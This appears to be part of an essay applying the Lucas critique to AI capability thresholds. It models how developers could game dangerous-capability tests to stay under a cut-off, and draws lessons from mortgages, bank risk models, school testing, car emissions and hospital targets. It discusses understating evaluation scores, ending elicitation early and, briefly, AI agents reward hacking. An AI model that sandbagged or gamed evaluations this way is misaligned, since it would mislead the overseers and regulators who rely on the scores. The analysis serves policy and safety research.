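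| Equation | Standard test detects the break | Corrected tests detect the break |
|---|---|---|
| Output | 3% | 11–17% |
| Inflation | 9% | 38–45% |

For output, the standard test's detection rate was below its false-alarm rate. Even the corrected tests missed most of the breaks. With about twice as much data, though, one of them detected 78% of the breaks in the inflation equation.

On actual US data from 1960 to 2005, the standard test found no break in output or inflation, while the corrected test found breaks in both and in the interest-rate rule. Lubik and Surico estimated that the rule changed in 1980, inflation in 1981 and output in 1983. This order fits Lucas's account, in which behaviour changes in response to policy. But this is only one episode, and there was also a deep recession in the early 1980s.

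Much of the disagreement with Rudebusch is about how much policy changed in 1979. Some estimates suggest that the Federal Reserve had previously raised interest rates by less than inflation rose, which can make expectations of inflation self-fulfilling. Rudebusch's method needed a stable economy, so he adjusted those estimates upwards by about 30%, whereas Lubik and Surico kept the weak response. When Lubik and Surico simulated a change between two firm policies, the corrected tests detected the break in inflation only 20–23% of the time. I think the critique is right in principle, but the effects were probably modest for ordinary adjustments of monetary policy, and they were larger when the whole approach changed.

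Given this record, testing for a break in the score–risk relationship is also unlikely to settle the question for AI. Lubik and Surico's simulations each had 143 quarters of data on variables that economists measure fairly well, while the biology evidence consists of a few trials. Evidence about thresholds will have to come mostly from what developers do, such as how hard they test and what they declare.

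### When the critique matters

The economic evidence suggests that a relationship is most likely to change when it depends on people's choices, when the new policy is large and well understood, and when people can easily adjust to it.

AI developers understand the policies because they wrote many of them. Workers and shopkeepers, by contrast, might need years to work out a central bank's new rule. Lucas saw an advantage in this kind of openness because people's responses are easier to predict when they and the policymaker understand the rule in the same way.

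The size of the change varies much more. Publishing a report costs a rich company little, while halting development indefinitely could make it lose its place in the market. McCallum's point about belief also applies, since a company has less reason to adjust to a halt that it imposed on itself, and can remove by rewriting its policy, than to a legal one. Existing laws are harder to escape but mostly require frameworks and reports, so few current rules are both burdensome and hard to avoid.

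A developer can save money by ending elicitation a week early, whereas removing a dangerous skill from a model without harming useful ones may be difficult. This suggests that thresholds will affect scores more readily than they affect risks, unless outside testers, whistleblowers or the company's own staff deter weak testing. How far a developer would go to stay below the cut-off also depends on how close its model is to it.

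The relationship between test scores and risk depends heavily on developers' choices, because the same company trains the model, runs most of the tests and builds the safeguards. Models of mortgage default had a similar weakness, since lenders chose which loans to make and what to record about them. The part of the relationship that depends on attackers, such as the trouble a novice has with cell cultures, is more stable.

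Lucas's theory fits AI less well in two respects. The economic relationships he studied averaged over millions of people, so one person's odd decision made no difference. There are only a handful of frontier AI developers, so a single company's change in testing practice can alter what the best available scores mean. Lucas also assumed that the government sets the policy rule and everyone else adjusts to it. AI developers can change the rule itself, by redefining a threshold or weakening the obligations it triggers, which gives them less need to game the score. A company's good record of honest testing under a policy it can revise would therefore be weak evidence of how it would behave under one it couldn't.

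## How a developer's best choice changes near a threshold

Economists usually answer the Lucas critique by deriving behaviour from individual choices. This approach has also become standard in computer science, as Jagadeesan, Mendler-Dünner and Hardt (2021) recount in *Alternative Microfoundations for Strategic Classification*. It works for a capability threshold too, and a small example with invented numbers is enough to show which way and how far scores move once they have consequences, and how much risk is left.

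### One cut-off, one decision

Suppose there are 100 AI models whose dangerous capabilities, c, are spread evenly from 0 to 100. The risk from a model without safeguards equals its capability. Honest testing gives it a score equal to its capability too, but the developer can lower the score by m points without changing the model, so the score is

s = c − m

Gaming the test to lower the score by m points costs the developer k × m²/2. With k = 0.04, hiding one point costs 0.02, five points cost 0.5 and ten points cost 2. It seems realistic that the cost rises faster than the number of points hidden, since stopping the tests a little early is easy and hiding a large capability is not. A score of 50 or more brings an obligation that costs the developer K = 2.

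A developer whose model is below 50 has no reason to do anything. If the model is at 55, hiding slightly more than five points costs about 0.5 and saves 2, so a developer that cares only about money will do it. At 65 the gaming would cost 4.5, and accepting the obligation is cheaper. The two costs are equal when

m = √(2K/k) = 10

So every model with c from 50 up to 60 gets a score just under 50. Developers hide no more points than this requires, because hiding extra points costs money and saves nothing.

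Economists call this pattern bunching, an excess of cases just on the more favorable side of a threshold. Before the policy, one model scored between 49 and 50, and its risk was 49.5. Now eleven models score in that range, and none score from 50 to 60. The ten additional models have an average risk of 55, which raises the group's average to about 54.5.

The relationship between score and risk also changes above the gap, because the obligation makes those models safer. If it removes 80% of a model's risk, a model that scores 60 carries a risk of 12, far less than one that scores just under 50. In the earlier notation, R₀(s) was s. R₁(s) is also s up to 49, then jumps to 54.5, has no value between 50 and 60, and equals s/5 from 60 on. A score of 60 is still an accurate measure of what the model can do without safeguards, which is one reason to publish test results both with and without them,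 as *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025) recommends.

Without a policy, the total risk from all 100 models is 5,000. If nobody gamed the test, the threshold would reduce it to 2,000. With gaming, the total is 2,440, because ten models with an average risk of 55 avoid safeguards that would have removed 80% of it. Gaming therefore loses about 15% of the possible reduction, but the policy still removes just over half of the risk. A policy can thus reduce risk even if it makes test scores less accurate, although anyone who still reads a score of 49 as a risk of 49 will underestimate the risk from the ten models that gamed the test.

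### Moving the cut-off

Computer scientists study this situation as strategic classification. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) starts from the finding that children do better at school when their parents own many books. A school could use this to choose pupils, but the method would stop working once parents found out and bought books they never read. In the paper's game, one player publishes a rule for accepting or rejecting people, and the other can then change the features the rule measures, at a cost. Acceptance is worth 2 more than rejection, so people change their features only if that costs less than 2, and only enough to qualify.

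For a broad class of costs, the best response is to keep the same kind of rule and shift it by the distance people are willing to move. In the threshold example, suppose the aim is to put safeguards on every model with a risk of 50 or more. A cut-off of 40 does this exactly. Developers whose models have a risk between 40 and 50 now lower their scores to just under 40, while those whose models have a risk of 50 or more would have to hide more than ten points and choose not to. Total risk returns to 2,000.

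With this correction, the developers of the models between 40 and 50 spend 6.7 in total on gaming, yet end up where honest testing and a cut-off of 50 would have left them. Hennessy and Goodhart (2023), in *Goodhart's Law and Machine Learning*, describe a similar result, in which everyone keeps manipulating the data although the rule already allows for it. They recommend taking clean historical data, working out how people would have manipulated it under each candidate rule, and choosing the rule that performs best on the manipulated version. This puts Lucas's advice into practice, but it requires knowing what manipulation costs, and few people outside a frontier AI developer could estimate its k.

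A policymaker who doesn't know k could recalibrate by trial and error. Suppose that after each round someone discovers the true risk of every model, and the policymaker lowers the cut-off by a point whenever the models just below it have an average risk of 50 or more. The cut-off falls from 50 to 45, where the models just below it have an average risk of 49.5 and the process stops. But models with c from 50 to 55 still escape, and total risk is 2,210. The policymaker might even see that no models score just above the cut-off and raise it to 55, which would start the process again.

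*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) defines both kinds of rule in general terms. A rule is performatively stable if it is the best rule for the data it produces, like the cut-off of 45 under this procedure. It is performatively optimal if no other rule would do better once people had responded, like the cut-off of 40. Repeated recalibration is guaranteed to reach a stable rule if behaviour responds weakly enough to changes in the rule and errors are measured in a suitably smooth way. Under these conditions, the stable rule is also close to the optimal one. Otherwise, recalibration can cycle forever. In one of the paper's examples, the outcome is 0 if the prediction is at least a half and 1 otherwise, so recalibration keeps flipping the prediction between 0 and 1. A count of wrongly classified AI models isn't a smooth measure of error, so the guarantee doesn't cover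 a simple cut-off.

A newer result, from *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026), is more encouraging. In the paper's model, outcomes depend partly on the prediction itself and partly on something the prediction can't affect. If the prediction's influence has strength β, each round of recalibration multiplies the distance from the stable point by β, so the process diverges when β is above 1. Adding a penalty δ for large predictions changes the multiplier to β/(1 + δ). With β = 2 and δ = 3, the distance halves every round, and the predictions settle on the right pattern, though not at the right scale. Two rounds are enough to calculate β if nothing else is changing. In AI, much else is changing, and a round of evidence as good as Active Site's laboratory trial takes more than a year.

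Recalibration is even harder when only some developers game the test. Suppose half do. A cut-off of 50 lets the gamers' models with true scores between 50 and 60 escape the obligation. A cut-off of 40 catches those models, but it also puts the obligation on honest developers' models between 40 and 50, while equally capable models from the gamers avoid it. No single cut-off is right for both groups. Jagadeesan and her co-authors prove a related result for strategic classification, that no stable rule of this kind exists if any fraction of people don't act strategically.

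### Heavier obligations and costlier gaming

The size of the distortion depends on the two costs through the formula √(2K/k). The table changes one assumption at a time and otherwise keeps the original numbers, including safeguards that remove 80% of the risk.

| Case | Models with c of 50 or more that escape | Average risk at scores of 49 to 50 | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| No policy | – | 49.5 | 5,000 |
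| Threshold, nobody games | None | 49.5 | 2,000 |
| Threshold with gaming | 50 to 60 | 54.5 | 2,440 |
| Obligation four times as costly | 50 to 70 | 59.5 | 2,960 |
| Gaming four times as costly | 50 to 55 | 52.0 | 2,210 |
| Developers lower the capability itself | 50 to 60 | 50.0 | 2,390 |
| High scores also earn money | 50 to 57 | 51.5 | 2,300 |

A costlier obligation would normally protect more, so holding its effect at 80% somewhat understates its benefit. Even if an obligation costing 8 removed all the risk from every model it applied to, though, the total would still be 2,450, slightly worse than with the original obligation, because twice as many models would avoid it. An obligation costing only 0.5 would match the original if it removed about 73% of the risk. This is a reason to be wary of making a halt in development depend on a score the developer produces itself, but it isn't a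 general argument for light rules. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) models a regulator, the creator of a general-purpose AI system and a specialist who adapts it, and finds that weak regulation can backfire. Its rules set a minimum for safety itself rather than for a score, so the two results are compatible.

Making gaming four times as costly halves the distance developers are willing to go. Audits can also deter gaming, by adding an expected penalty. *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (Ebrahimi and Franceschetti, 2026) calculates this penalty as the chance of being caught times the resulting loss. In the paper's example, a loan applicant who falls short can earn a credential at a cost of 0.6 or misreport assets at a cost of 0.2, and loses 2 if caught misreporting. With a 5% chance of detection, misreporting has an expected cost of 0.3, so the applicant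 cheats. With a 40% chance, the expected cost is 1.0, so the applicant earns the credential.

In the threshold example, a 10% chance of losing 15 adds an expected 1.5 to the cost of any gaming, however small. A developer would then spend at most 0.5 on lowering the score, enough to lower it by five points. If the loss were 20, the expected penalty would equal the cost of the obligation, and nobody would hide even one point. Raising k, by contrast, would still leave gaming worthwhile for a developer whose model is only just over the threshold. Audits of this kind need someone who can tell gaming from an honest failure to find a capability, which may be the hardest part.

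### Gaming or a real response

So far developers have changed only the score. They could instead leave out training data or skip a stage of training, so that the model really is less capable. Suppose this takes as much effort as gaming the test did. The same ten models move to just under 50 and leave the same gap above it, so the scores look identical in the two cases, but now they are accurate. The average risk at scores of 49 to 50 is about 50, as a naive reader would expect.

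However, total risk falls only to 2,390, barely less than with gaming. This is because a model at 55 with safeguards carries a risk of 11, while the same model brought down to just under 50 has no safeguards and carries a risk of almost 50. The scores stay calibrated, but the policy gains very little from that, because its effect on risk also depends on how much protection there is just below the threshold.

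Miller, Milli and Hardt (2019), in *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise*, distinguish gaming from improvement by whether a person's response to a rule changes the outcome being predicted. Suppose an applicant for a programming job contributes to more open-source projects. This is improvement if the work makes them a better programmer, but if good programmers merely tend to contribute more, the extra contributions change only the prediction. Miller and colleagues prove that designing a rule that reliably encourages improvement is at least as hard as discovering what causes what. For a biology threshold, designing such a rule requires knowing which parts of a model's ability help an attacker, and that knowledge is also missing for calibration.

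A test can encourage developers to reduce a dangerous capability even if what it measures doesn't itself cause harm. In another example from the paper, a rule depends only on a symptom, but changing the symptom and its cause together is easier than changing the symptom alone. Perhaps leaving certain virology papers out of the training data is easier than getting a model to fail hundreds of questions convincingly. The skill would then fall along with the score. If both options are available and the effort each takes rises as in the example, a developer will use some of each, and more of the easier one. When lowering the capability takes three times as much effort as gaming for the same drop in the score, three quarters of the total drop comes from gaming.

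Distinguishing a real change from a change in reporting requires a second source of information. Kleven and Waseem (2012), in *Behavioral Responses to Notches*, studied Pakistani income tax, which rose abruptly at certain incomes and left a cluster of taxpayers just below each one. These people might have earned less or only reported less. Kleven and Waseem compared the taxpayers' reports with their employers' wage reports, because false reports are rare when a third party supplies the figure. They found that about two thirds of the response among wage earners was real. For AI, the equivalent source would be an outside tester with full access to the same model.

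### A gradual schedule

Abrupt cut-offs cause much of the trouble in the example. Suppose instead that the obligation's cost rises steadily with the score, from 0 at a score of 0 to 2 at a score of 100, and the share of risk it removes rises in step from 0 to 80%. With honest testing, developers as a group pay as much as they did under the honest cut-off. Lowering the score by one point now saves 0.02 wherever the model is. A developer keeps gaming until the next bit costs as much as it saves:

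m = slope / k = 0.02 / 0.04 = 0.5

Under the gradual schedule, every developer hides half a point, apart from a negligible effect at the very bottom of the scale. Scores show no bunching or gap, and adding half a point to each one restores the calibration. Total risk is about 2,353. This is higher than under a cut-off of 50 with honest testing, because the gradual schedule applies some safeguards to harmless models, but lower than under the same cut-off with gaming. Gaming adds only 20 to total risk under the gradual schedule, compared with 440 under the cut-off. The comparison assumes that half the safeguards can remove half the risk. This is plausible for monitoring and access restrictions, but it is harder to see how a halt could be applied by half.

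Hennessy and Goodhart derive this result in general. If the cost of manipulation depends on its absolute size, everyone facing the same linear rule manipulates by the same amount, and changing the rule's constant corrects for it. If the cost depends on the percentage change, as it might with financial accounts, people with larger true values manipulate more, and the slope has to change instead. Lucas's inflation line could also change in either its constant or its slope. Hennessy and Goodhart cite Frankel and Kartik on the case where people differ in ways that make it impossible to remove the error completely.

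Kleven and Waseem found a similar contrast between abrupt and gradual rules. In 2008 Pakistan offered wage earners an alternative schedule in which the tax rate on additional income rose at certain points, but the total bill no longer jumped. Bunching disappeared where the old jumps had been. At the new points, any bunching was small and not statistically significant.

### When a high score sells

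Developers usually want high scores, because customers compare models by their benchmark results. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) reports that Meta privately tested 27 variants on a popular leaderboard before releasing Llama 4. If the variants were equally good and their scores differed only by luck, the best of the 27 would score about two standard deviations above the average. A developer can also try to influence which questions count. Esposito and Zhang show that developers gain more from such influence when the stakes attached to the score are higher.

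Suppose each point of score earns a developer 0.12. The developer will then inflate its score by three points, where the next point would cost as much as it earns. Away from the threshold, scores therefore overstate risk by three points, so a score of 40 indicates a risk of 37.

Near the threshold the two incentives conflict. A developer that stays under 50 now gives up revenue as well as spending effort, and only developers of models with c up to 57 do it. Models with c between 47 and 50 also score just under the cut-off, because their developers inflate the scores less than they otherwise would. If each point earned 0.4, a fifth of what the obligation costs, no developer with a model above 50 would find it worthwhile to avoid the obligation.

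The wish to advertise a high score discourages developers from hiding capability only if customers and regulators care about the same score. This is roughly the case in cybersecurity and automated research, where the dangerous skill is close to one that companies pay for. Hardly anyone buys a model for its knowledge of how to make a virus, so a developer can advertise a high coding score while keeping its biology score low. The incentive to hide capability is therefore probably strongest for biological weapons.

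### What the example leaves out

The example assumes that developers respond perfectly, but real people often don't. In Pakistan, about 90% of the wage earners whose income was slightly above a jump in tax stayed there, even though they could have worked less and taken home more. If developers responded as rarely, only one model would escape instead of ten, and gaming would add 44 to total risk. Jagadeesan and colleagues report no jump in American credit scores at a cut-off widely used for loans, or in Yelp restaurant ratings at the points where the site rounds up to the next half star. New York's high school exit exams did show jumps, because teachers nudged pupils over the pass mark as they graded. A developer that runs its own tests has at least as much control over the results as those teachers had, so the assumption of a perfect response may fit AI developers better than it fits most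 taxpayers.

Even so, a missing range of scores would be hard to find. Anagol, Davids and colleagues (2022) note in *Diffuse Bunching with Frictions* that standard bunching estimates need only anonymous counts of tax returns at each income. The estimates also need many returns, whereas a handful of companies each release a few frontier models a year and test them in different ways.

Concern for safety can change the result a good deal. Suppose a developer values each unit of risk avoided at 0.025. It then counts giving up the safeguards on a model at 50 as a loss of 1, half the cost of the obligation, and the range of models that escape the obligation shrinks from ten points to less than seven. At a value of 0.05, the developer never games the test, but it would also have installed the safeguards on any model above 50 if there were no threshold. Thresholds therefore matter most for companies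 that care somewhat, or whose concern might give way under competition. Reputation works more like an audit, since its deterrent effect depends on how likely someone is to find out and how much the company would then lose.

The assumption that developers know c is probably the least realistic. If a first week of testing gives a score of 49, and another week might give anything from 49 to 60, a developer can stop there without hiding anything it knows. This makes gaming easier than the example suggests and harder to distinguish from saving time. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* recommends keeping a safety margin for this kind of uncertainty. Lowering the cut-off from 50 to 40 would create such a margin, but the margin has to grow if the obligation becomes heavier.

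The example also has only one test, which each developer takes once. Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, prove that AI agents shift effort away from whatever an evaluation doesn't cover, though their proof is about the agents rather than their developers. *A Benchmark for Strategic Auditee Gaming Under Continuous Compliance Monitoring* (2026) points out that most of this theory covers one encounter, whereas compliance goes on for years. A company under continuous monitoring can choose when it measures, what evidence it keeps and how it defines the measure. Repetition also gives inspectors more chances to notice a pattern, so it isn't obvious whether the company or the inspectors gain.

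## What happened when scores gained consequences in other fields

Lenders, banks, schools, carmakers and hospitals have all used scores that later acquired consequences, and in each field researchers have measured what happened next. In most of these cases, the score began to make things look better than they were. In English hospitals, though, a blunt target distorted doctors' decisions but still seems to have saved lives. These cases are useful evidence of how a score's meaning can change, but they are a poor guide to how far scores will move in AI, where the tests and incentives are different.

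### Mortgages: information that lenders stopped collecting

American mortgage lenders rely heavily on two easily documented figures, the borrower's FICO credit score and the size of the loan relative to the value of the house. A loan officer can also notice things that are hard to prove to anyone else, such as that the applicant may soon lose their job or that the appraisal is inflated. Economists call this soft information. Collecting it takes time, and lenders do it mainly because they lose money if the borrower defaults.

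Lenders sold about 30% of new subprime mortgages, which go to riskier borrowers, to investors in 1997 and almost 85% in 2006. This practice is called securitization. Investors could check a loan's documented figures, so they based prices on those and didn't pay for a loan officer's impressions, which they couldn't verify.

In *The Failure of Models That Predict Failure* (2009 draft, published 2015), Rajan, Seru and Vig examined how this affected predictions of default. They fitted a statistical model to loans made from 1997 to 2000, using only documented facts, and used it to predict how many later loans would default within two years. The model predicted about 6% for loans made in 2004, but 13.9% defaulted. The error grew from 7.8 percentage points for those loans to 14.7 for loans made in 2005 and 25.5 for 2006.

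Falling house prices explain part of this, but not the error for 2004, because national prices did not fall in the two years after lenders made those loans. For the later loans, Rajan and his co-authors refitted the model each year and also gave it the actual future path of house prices, which no forecaster had at the time. Refitting alone reduced the errors to 8.3 points for 2005 and 15.1 for 2006, and adding house prices reduced them to 4.9 and 6.1. They also ran the same exercise within the 1990s, when lenders' incentives were changing much less. For loans with little documentation, the average error was close to zero.

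Other evidence suggests that lenders had stopped using soft information. Credit scores and loan-to-value ratios explained about 3% of the variation in interest rates on new loans in 1997 and almost 50% in 2006, so lenders were apparently giving much less weight to anything else. The default model also did worst for borrowers with low credit scores and little documentation, for whom a loan officer's impressions had been most valuable.

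The credit score probably still measured what it always had. If borrowers had been inflating their scores, the scores should have dropped again soon after they got their loans. Such drops were more common among borrowers with high scores, but the default model's errors were largest for borrowers with low ones. The people who got loans at a given score had changed, because lenders no longer turned away those who looked bad for reasons a score doesn't capture. This is the closest thing to a Lucas-type break in a risk score, and it didn't require borrowers to game the score.

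*Why Do Models That Predict Failure Fail?* (Kiefer and Mayock, 2020) seriously challenges this interpretation. Kiefer and Mayock studied millions of mortgages made between 2004 and 2016 and found that default models, both traditional and machine-learning, also predicted badly after 2008, when the kind of securitization Rajan and colleagues studied had almost vanished. They attribute this to changes in the economy, which alter what happens to a borrower with a given score after the loan is made.

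A failed prediction on its own is weak evidence about incentives. Low-scoring borrowers may also suffer most in a downturn, which could produce some of the same pattern of errors. But a changing economy doesn't obviously explain why interest rates came to depend so much more on documented facts. I think lenders' incentives did change what the score meant. I also think the errors of 5 to 6 points that remain after adjusting for house prices are a better guide to the size of that effect than the unadjusted errors, though they may still partly reflect the economy.

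AI developers also have soft information, such as an expert's sense that a model is close to succeeding at a task it keeps failing. OpenAI's framework allows its advisory group to clear a model on automated scores alone if those scores are below the cut-offs. A developer that needs only the scores has less reason to pay for the expert's opinion. The scores could then become a worse guide to risk, even if testers produce them the same way as before.

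### Banks: estimates that began to cost money

Regulators require banks to fund part of their lending with shareholders' money, called capital, which absorbs losses when borrowers fail to repay. Banks generally want to hold less capital than regulators want them to. Until 2007, German banks had to hold the same amount against almost any unsecured loan to a company, however risky the company was. A new international standard, Basel II, then allowed them to use their own estimates of each borrower's probability of default, so a lower estimate reduced the capital they had to hold.

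Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2021), in *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, a working-paper version of an article published in 2022, used Germany's gradual introduction of the new rules. Only 45 of the 1,603 banks in their data adopted the new approach, and supervisors approved each bank's models one portfolio at a time over several years. A company might therefore borrow from two banks that both estimated its chance of defaulting within a year, one whose estimate already determined the bank's capital requirement and one whose estimate did not yet.

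For the same company in the same year, default estimates that determined capital were 22% to 29% lower than those that did not. This reduced the capital requirement for a typical borrower by 12.5% to 17.5%. The estimates that did not determine capital closely matched actual defaults in 2008 and were slightly too pessimistic afterwards, while those that did were too low in every year from 2008 to 2012. Behn and colleagues calculate that using actual default rates would have increased the capital required for the part of these loans not covered by collateral by €34.7 billion, or 76%.

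Banks underestimated risk most when they had the most to gain. Banks with little spare capital gave lower risk estimates for the same company, and so did banks that depended more on lending for their income. The banks also charged somewhat higher interest rates on the loans whose risk they were understating, 8.8% on average compared with 7.9%, which suggests that they knew these loans were risky. Larger banks understated risk less, possibly because they had other ways to reduce their capital requirements.

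Slightly lowering a borrower's estimated default probability reduces the capital a bank must hold most when the borrower is very safe. In the group of loans rated safest, banks reported an average default probability of 0.06%, but 0.53% of the loans defaulted, nearly nine times the estimate. In the group rated riskiest, defaults were only 1.2 times the estimate. Some of this difference would appear even if banks reported honestly, because a group of loans chosen for its low estimates will include many whose risk the models underestimated by accident.

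#### How the estimates fell

The bias was in the estimates for new loans. Among loans that the new rules covered, estimates for those made in the year after the reform were too low by a wider margin than estimates for those made in the year before. The difference was about 0.8 percentage points in 2009 and 1 point in 2010. When existing loans moved to the new rules, their estimates didn't change significantly. Banks needed permission to alter an approved model, and a sudden fall in the estimates would have attracted supervisors' attention.

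Behn and colleagues suspect the inputs changed. Some models use judgements about matters such as the quality of a company's management, and a bank can leave out an unfavourable impression without changing the model. They say their findings aren't about outright fraud. A supervisor who checked the model's code and past record might find nothing wrong.

The approved models were also better than the unapproved ones at telling which borrowers would default, so their estimates ranked borrowers well while being too low on average. An AI benchmark might likewise rank AI models correctly, and pass every check of whether better models score higher, while understating the ability of all of them. That would matter a great deal for a threshold, because whether a model crosses it depends on its score, not its rank.

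The bias lasted despite annual checks against actual defaults. In *Banks' Next Top Model*, Sizova (2022) studied revisions to banks' risk models and found that existing penalties gave banks only weak incentives to improve their models and failed to deter misreporting. External ratings may have helped more. Behn and colleagues found less underreporting for the very few companies that had them, perhaps because supervisors could compare the banks' estimates with the agencies' ratings.

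Banks that adopted the new approach increased their lending by about 9% relative to the others. Those loans were at least as risky as loans under the old rules but had less capital behind them, which made the banks less able to absorb losses. More lending also has benefits, but the study doesn't compare them with that risk.

It also shifted business towards the banks whose estimates had become less reliable. Something similar could happen in AI if developers that avoid an obligation release sooner or charge less. Scores could then become less informative about the models people use, even if most developers tested honestly.

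In a later review, Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2025) favour simpler rules such as a leverage ratio, which sets capital according to a bank's total assets and ignores its risk estimates. The closest equivalent in AI regulation is a threshold based on the number of computing operations used in training. It is also crude because it ignores estimates of risk, and it leaves less room for judgement.

### Schools: gains that did not travel

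In Texas during the 1990s, pupils had to pass a state test to graduate from high school, and the results affected teachers' evaluations and sometimes their pay. Scores rose so fast that people called it the Texas miracle. *What Do Test Scores in Texas Tell Us?* (Klein, Hamilton and colleagues, 2000) compared the state scores with results from the National Assessment of Educational Progress, which tests a sample of pupils across the country and had no consequences for Texan teachers.

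Between 1994 and 1998, reading scores for nine- and ten-year-olds in Texas rose by 0.31 to 0.49 standard deviations on the state test, depending on ethnic group. On the national test they rose by 0.13 to 0.15, roughly in line with the rest of the country. In mathematics, Texas pupils of the same age improved faster than those in other states on the national test, but their gains on the state test were larger. The gap between black and white pupils shrank quickly on the state test but grew slightly on the national test.

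Klein and colleagues think narrow preparation is a plausible explanation. Texas published its questions after each test, and the next year's looked much the same, so practising similar questions could raise scores without much effect on anything else. Teachers gave the Texas test to their own pupils, whereas trained outsiders usually gave the national one. But the two tests did not cover exactly the same material, and the study did not establish what caused the difference in results.

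A smaller part of the study shows more clearly how consequences affect a score. About 2,000 pupils in 20 Texas schools took the state tests and, a few weeks later, three other tests with no stakes. For individual pupils, the state mathematics score had a correlation of 0.46 with another mathematics test, which is lower than usual but respectable. For school averages, that correlation was 0.02, while the three no-stakes tests had correlations of 0.71 to 0.88 with one another.

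So the state test still helped show which pupils were better at mathematics, but in this sample it was almost no help in showing which schools were. With only 20 schools, the true correlation could be as high as about 0.45, and Klein and colleagues warn that the schools weren't representative even of their region. If the pattern is real, one likely reason is that schools differed in how hard they prepared for the test, while pupils in the same school got similar preparation. A comparison between AI companies would have the same weakness if some test their models harder than others. Comparing two models from the same company is safer, provided the company hasn't changed its methods in between.

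Education Next's *RAND versus RAND* recounts that another RAND team had recently praised Texas's gains on the national test. The dispute is mainly about how much Texan children really learned.

#### Before and after in Chicago

Unlike Texas, Chicago allows a clean before-and-after comparison, because its schools had used the Iowa Test of Basic Skills for years before the city attached heavy consequences to it in 1996–97. Schools where fewer than 15% of pupils met the national norm in reading went on probation, and their staff could lose their jobs if results didn't improve. Pupils in three grades had to reach a minimum score to move up.

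*Accountability, Incentives and Behavior* (Jacob 2002, an early version of a 2005 article) compared Chicago's scores under the policy with the city's earlier trends and with scores in other Midwestern cities that had no such policy. Chicago's scores had moved in step with those of the other cities until 1996. The policy then raised scores by about 0.35 standard deviations in mathematics and 0.25 in reading. Schools with weaker records, which were at greater risk of probation, improved more. Scores on a separate state test that carried no such consequences showed no comparable jump.

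Results on individual questions help to explain the difference. In mathematics, pupils improved most at computation and number concepts, which the Iowa test emphasises, and hardly at all at estimation, interpreting data or solving multi-step problems. In reading, they improved most on questions near the end of the test, which suggests they were trying harder for longer.

Trying harder on a test is a form of elicitation, and it makes the score a better measure of ability. Chicago's earlier reading scores may have been too low because pupils had little reason to finish the test. A capability threshold gives AI developers the opposite incentive, since extra effort in testing can only make the obligation more likely to apply. The effect of consequences on a test's quality therefore depends on whether the person who controls the effort wants a high or low score.

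Chicago's teachers also changed who took the test. The share of pupils in special education, whom schools could often exempt, rose from 11.6% to 13.9%. Some teachers cheated outright. In *Rotten Apples*, Jacob and Levitt looked for suspicious answer patterns and unexpected jumps in scores, and estimated that serious cheating occurred in at least 4% to 5% of the city's elementary classrooms each year. Cheating became more common when the incentives grew stronger, but it accounts for only a very small part of the overall gain, and most of the distortion came from behaviour that a teacher could defend as ordinary teaching.

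Accountability can also do some good. Columbia Business School describes a study of No Child Left Behind, the 2002 law that required every state to test its pupils and judge its schools by the results. States set different standards, so a school under threat in one state would have been safe in another. In the study, this pressure had neutral or positive effects on pupils' progress in reading, mathematics and science tests that carried no consequences. In Chicago too, the extra skill at computation was presumably real, but anyone who took the Iowa scores as a measure of mathematics in general would have badly overestimated the improvement.

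### Cars: the laboratory and the road

European carmakers have to measure their cars' fuel consumption and carbon dioxide emissions in a laboratory test. According to a research brief from the Cato Institute, no European policy depended directly on these figures before 2007. The EU then introduced emissions standards, and individual countries introduced taxes that favoured cars with low test results.

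Reynaert and Sallee (2021), in *Who Benefits When Firms Game Corrective Policies?*, compared cars' laboratory fuel figures with their fuel use on the road, using data from a Dutch company whose payment cards track drivers' fuel purchases. Reynaert told the trade magazine Lubes'n'Greases that in 2004 cars used about 10% more fuel on the road than in the laboratory, which he considered normal. The two economists report in the Cato Institute's *Who Benefits When Firms Game Corrective Policies* that the average gap was above 50% for cars from 2014.

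A car with a laboratory rating of 5 litres per 100 kilometres would therefore have used about 5.5 litres on the road in 2004 and more than 7.5 litres ten years later. In the notation for scores and risk, R₁(5) was at least a third higher than R₀(5). The change is easier to see here than in the other cases because the laboratory rating and road fuel use are in the same units, and nobody has to estimate what one implies about the other.

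About 65% of the improvement in cars' laboratory results since the policy began did not occur on the road. Reynaert and Sallee value the missing emissions reductions at $1.2 billion a year across Europe from 2010 to 2014. Cars still became more efficient, though some of that improvement would probably have happened without the policy.

The timing suggests that the policy widened the gap, which was stable until the figures had consequences and then grew across the industry. Driving habits could also have changed, but it is hard to see why they would change this much and in favour of newer models.

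Reynaert and Sallee found that car buyers probably gained overall when carmakers gamed the test. Gaming it was cheaper than improving the engine, and carmakers passed on enough of the saving in lower prices to outweigh what misled buyers lost. The harm fell on everyone affected by the extra emissions. Buyers therefore had less reason to expose false ratings than their fuel bills would suggest. An AI company's customers would have even less reason to object to a weak biology test, since few of them would notice the difference and stronger safeguards might get in their way.

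### Hospitals: a distorted target that helped

From 2004, English emergency departments had to discharge, admit or transfer 98% of patients within four hours of arrival. The government later lowered the target to 95%. Managers at hospitals that did badly risked being fired, according to *The Effect of Wait Time Targets in Emergency Departments*, a summary from the National Bureau of Economic Research.

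The four-hour target seems to invite gaming. It gives hospitals a reason to hurry a patient who has waited three hours and fifty minutes, whatever their condition, but not one who has already waited four hours and ten minutes. Gruber, Hoe and Stoye (2023), in *Saving Lives by Tying Hands*, found an excess of patients leaving just before the limit. They used the shape of this bunching to estimate how long patients would have waited without the target, assuming that waiting times would otherwise tail off smoothly.

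They found that the target reduced affected patients' time in the department by 21 minutes. Doctors also treated patients more intensively and admitted more of them to hospital, which is expensive but ends the wait that the target measures. Yet mortality among affected patients fell by 14%.

The extra admissions might have saved those lives, which would mean the distortion itself helped patients. Gruber and colleagues think the shorter waits were responsible. In a VoxEU article, they explain that mortality fell more in groups of patients whose waits fell more, but not in groups whose admissions rose more. They acknowledge that this comparison doesn't prove cause and effect. Their view is consistent with a later study of more than five million patients in England, described in HealthExec's *Patients waiting 5-plus hours in the ED before hospital admission*. The study found one extra death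 for every 82 people whose admission was delayed by six to eight hours.

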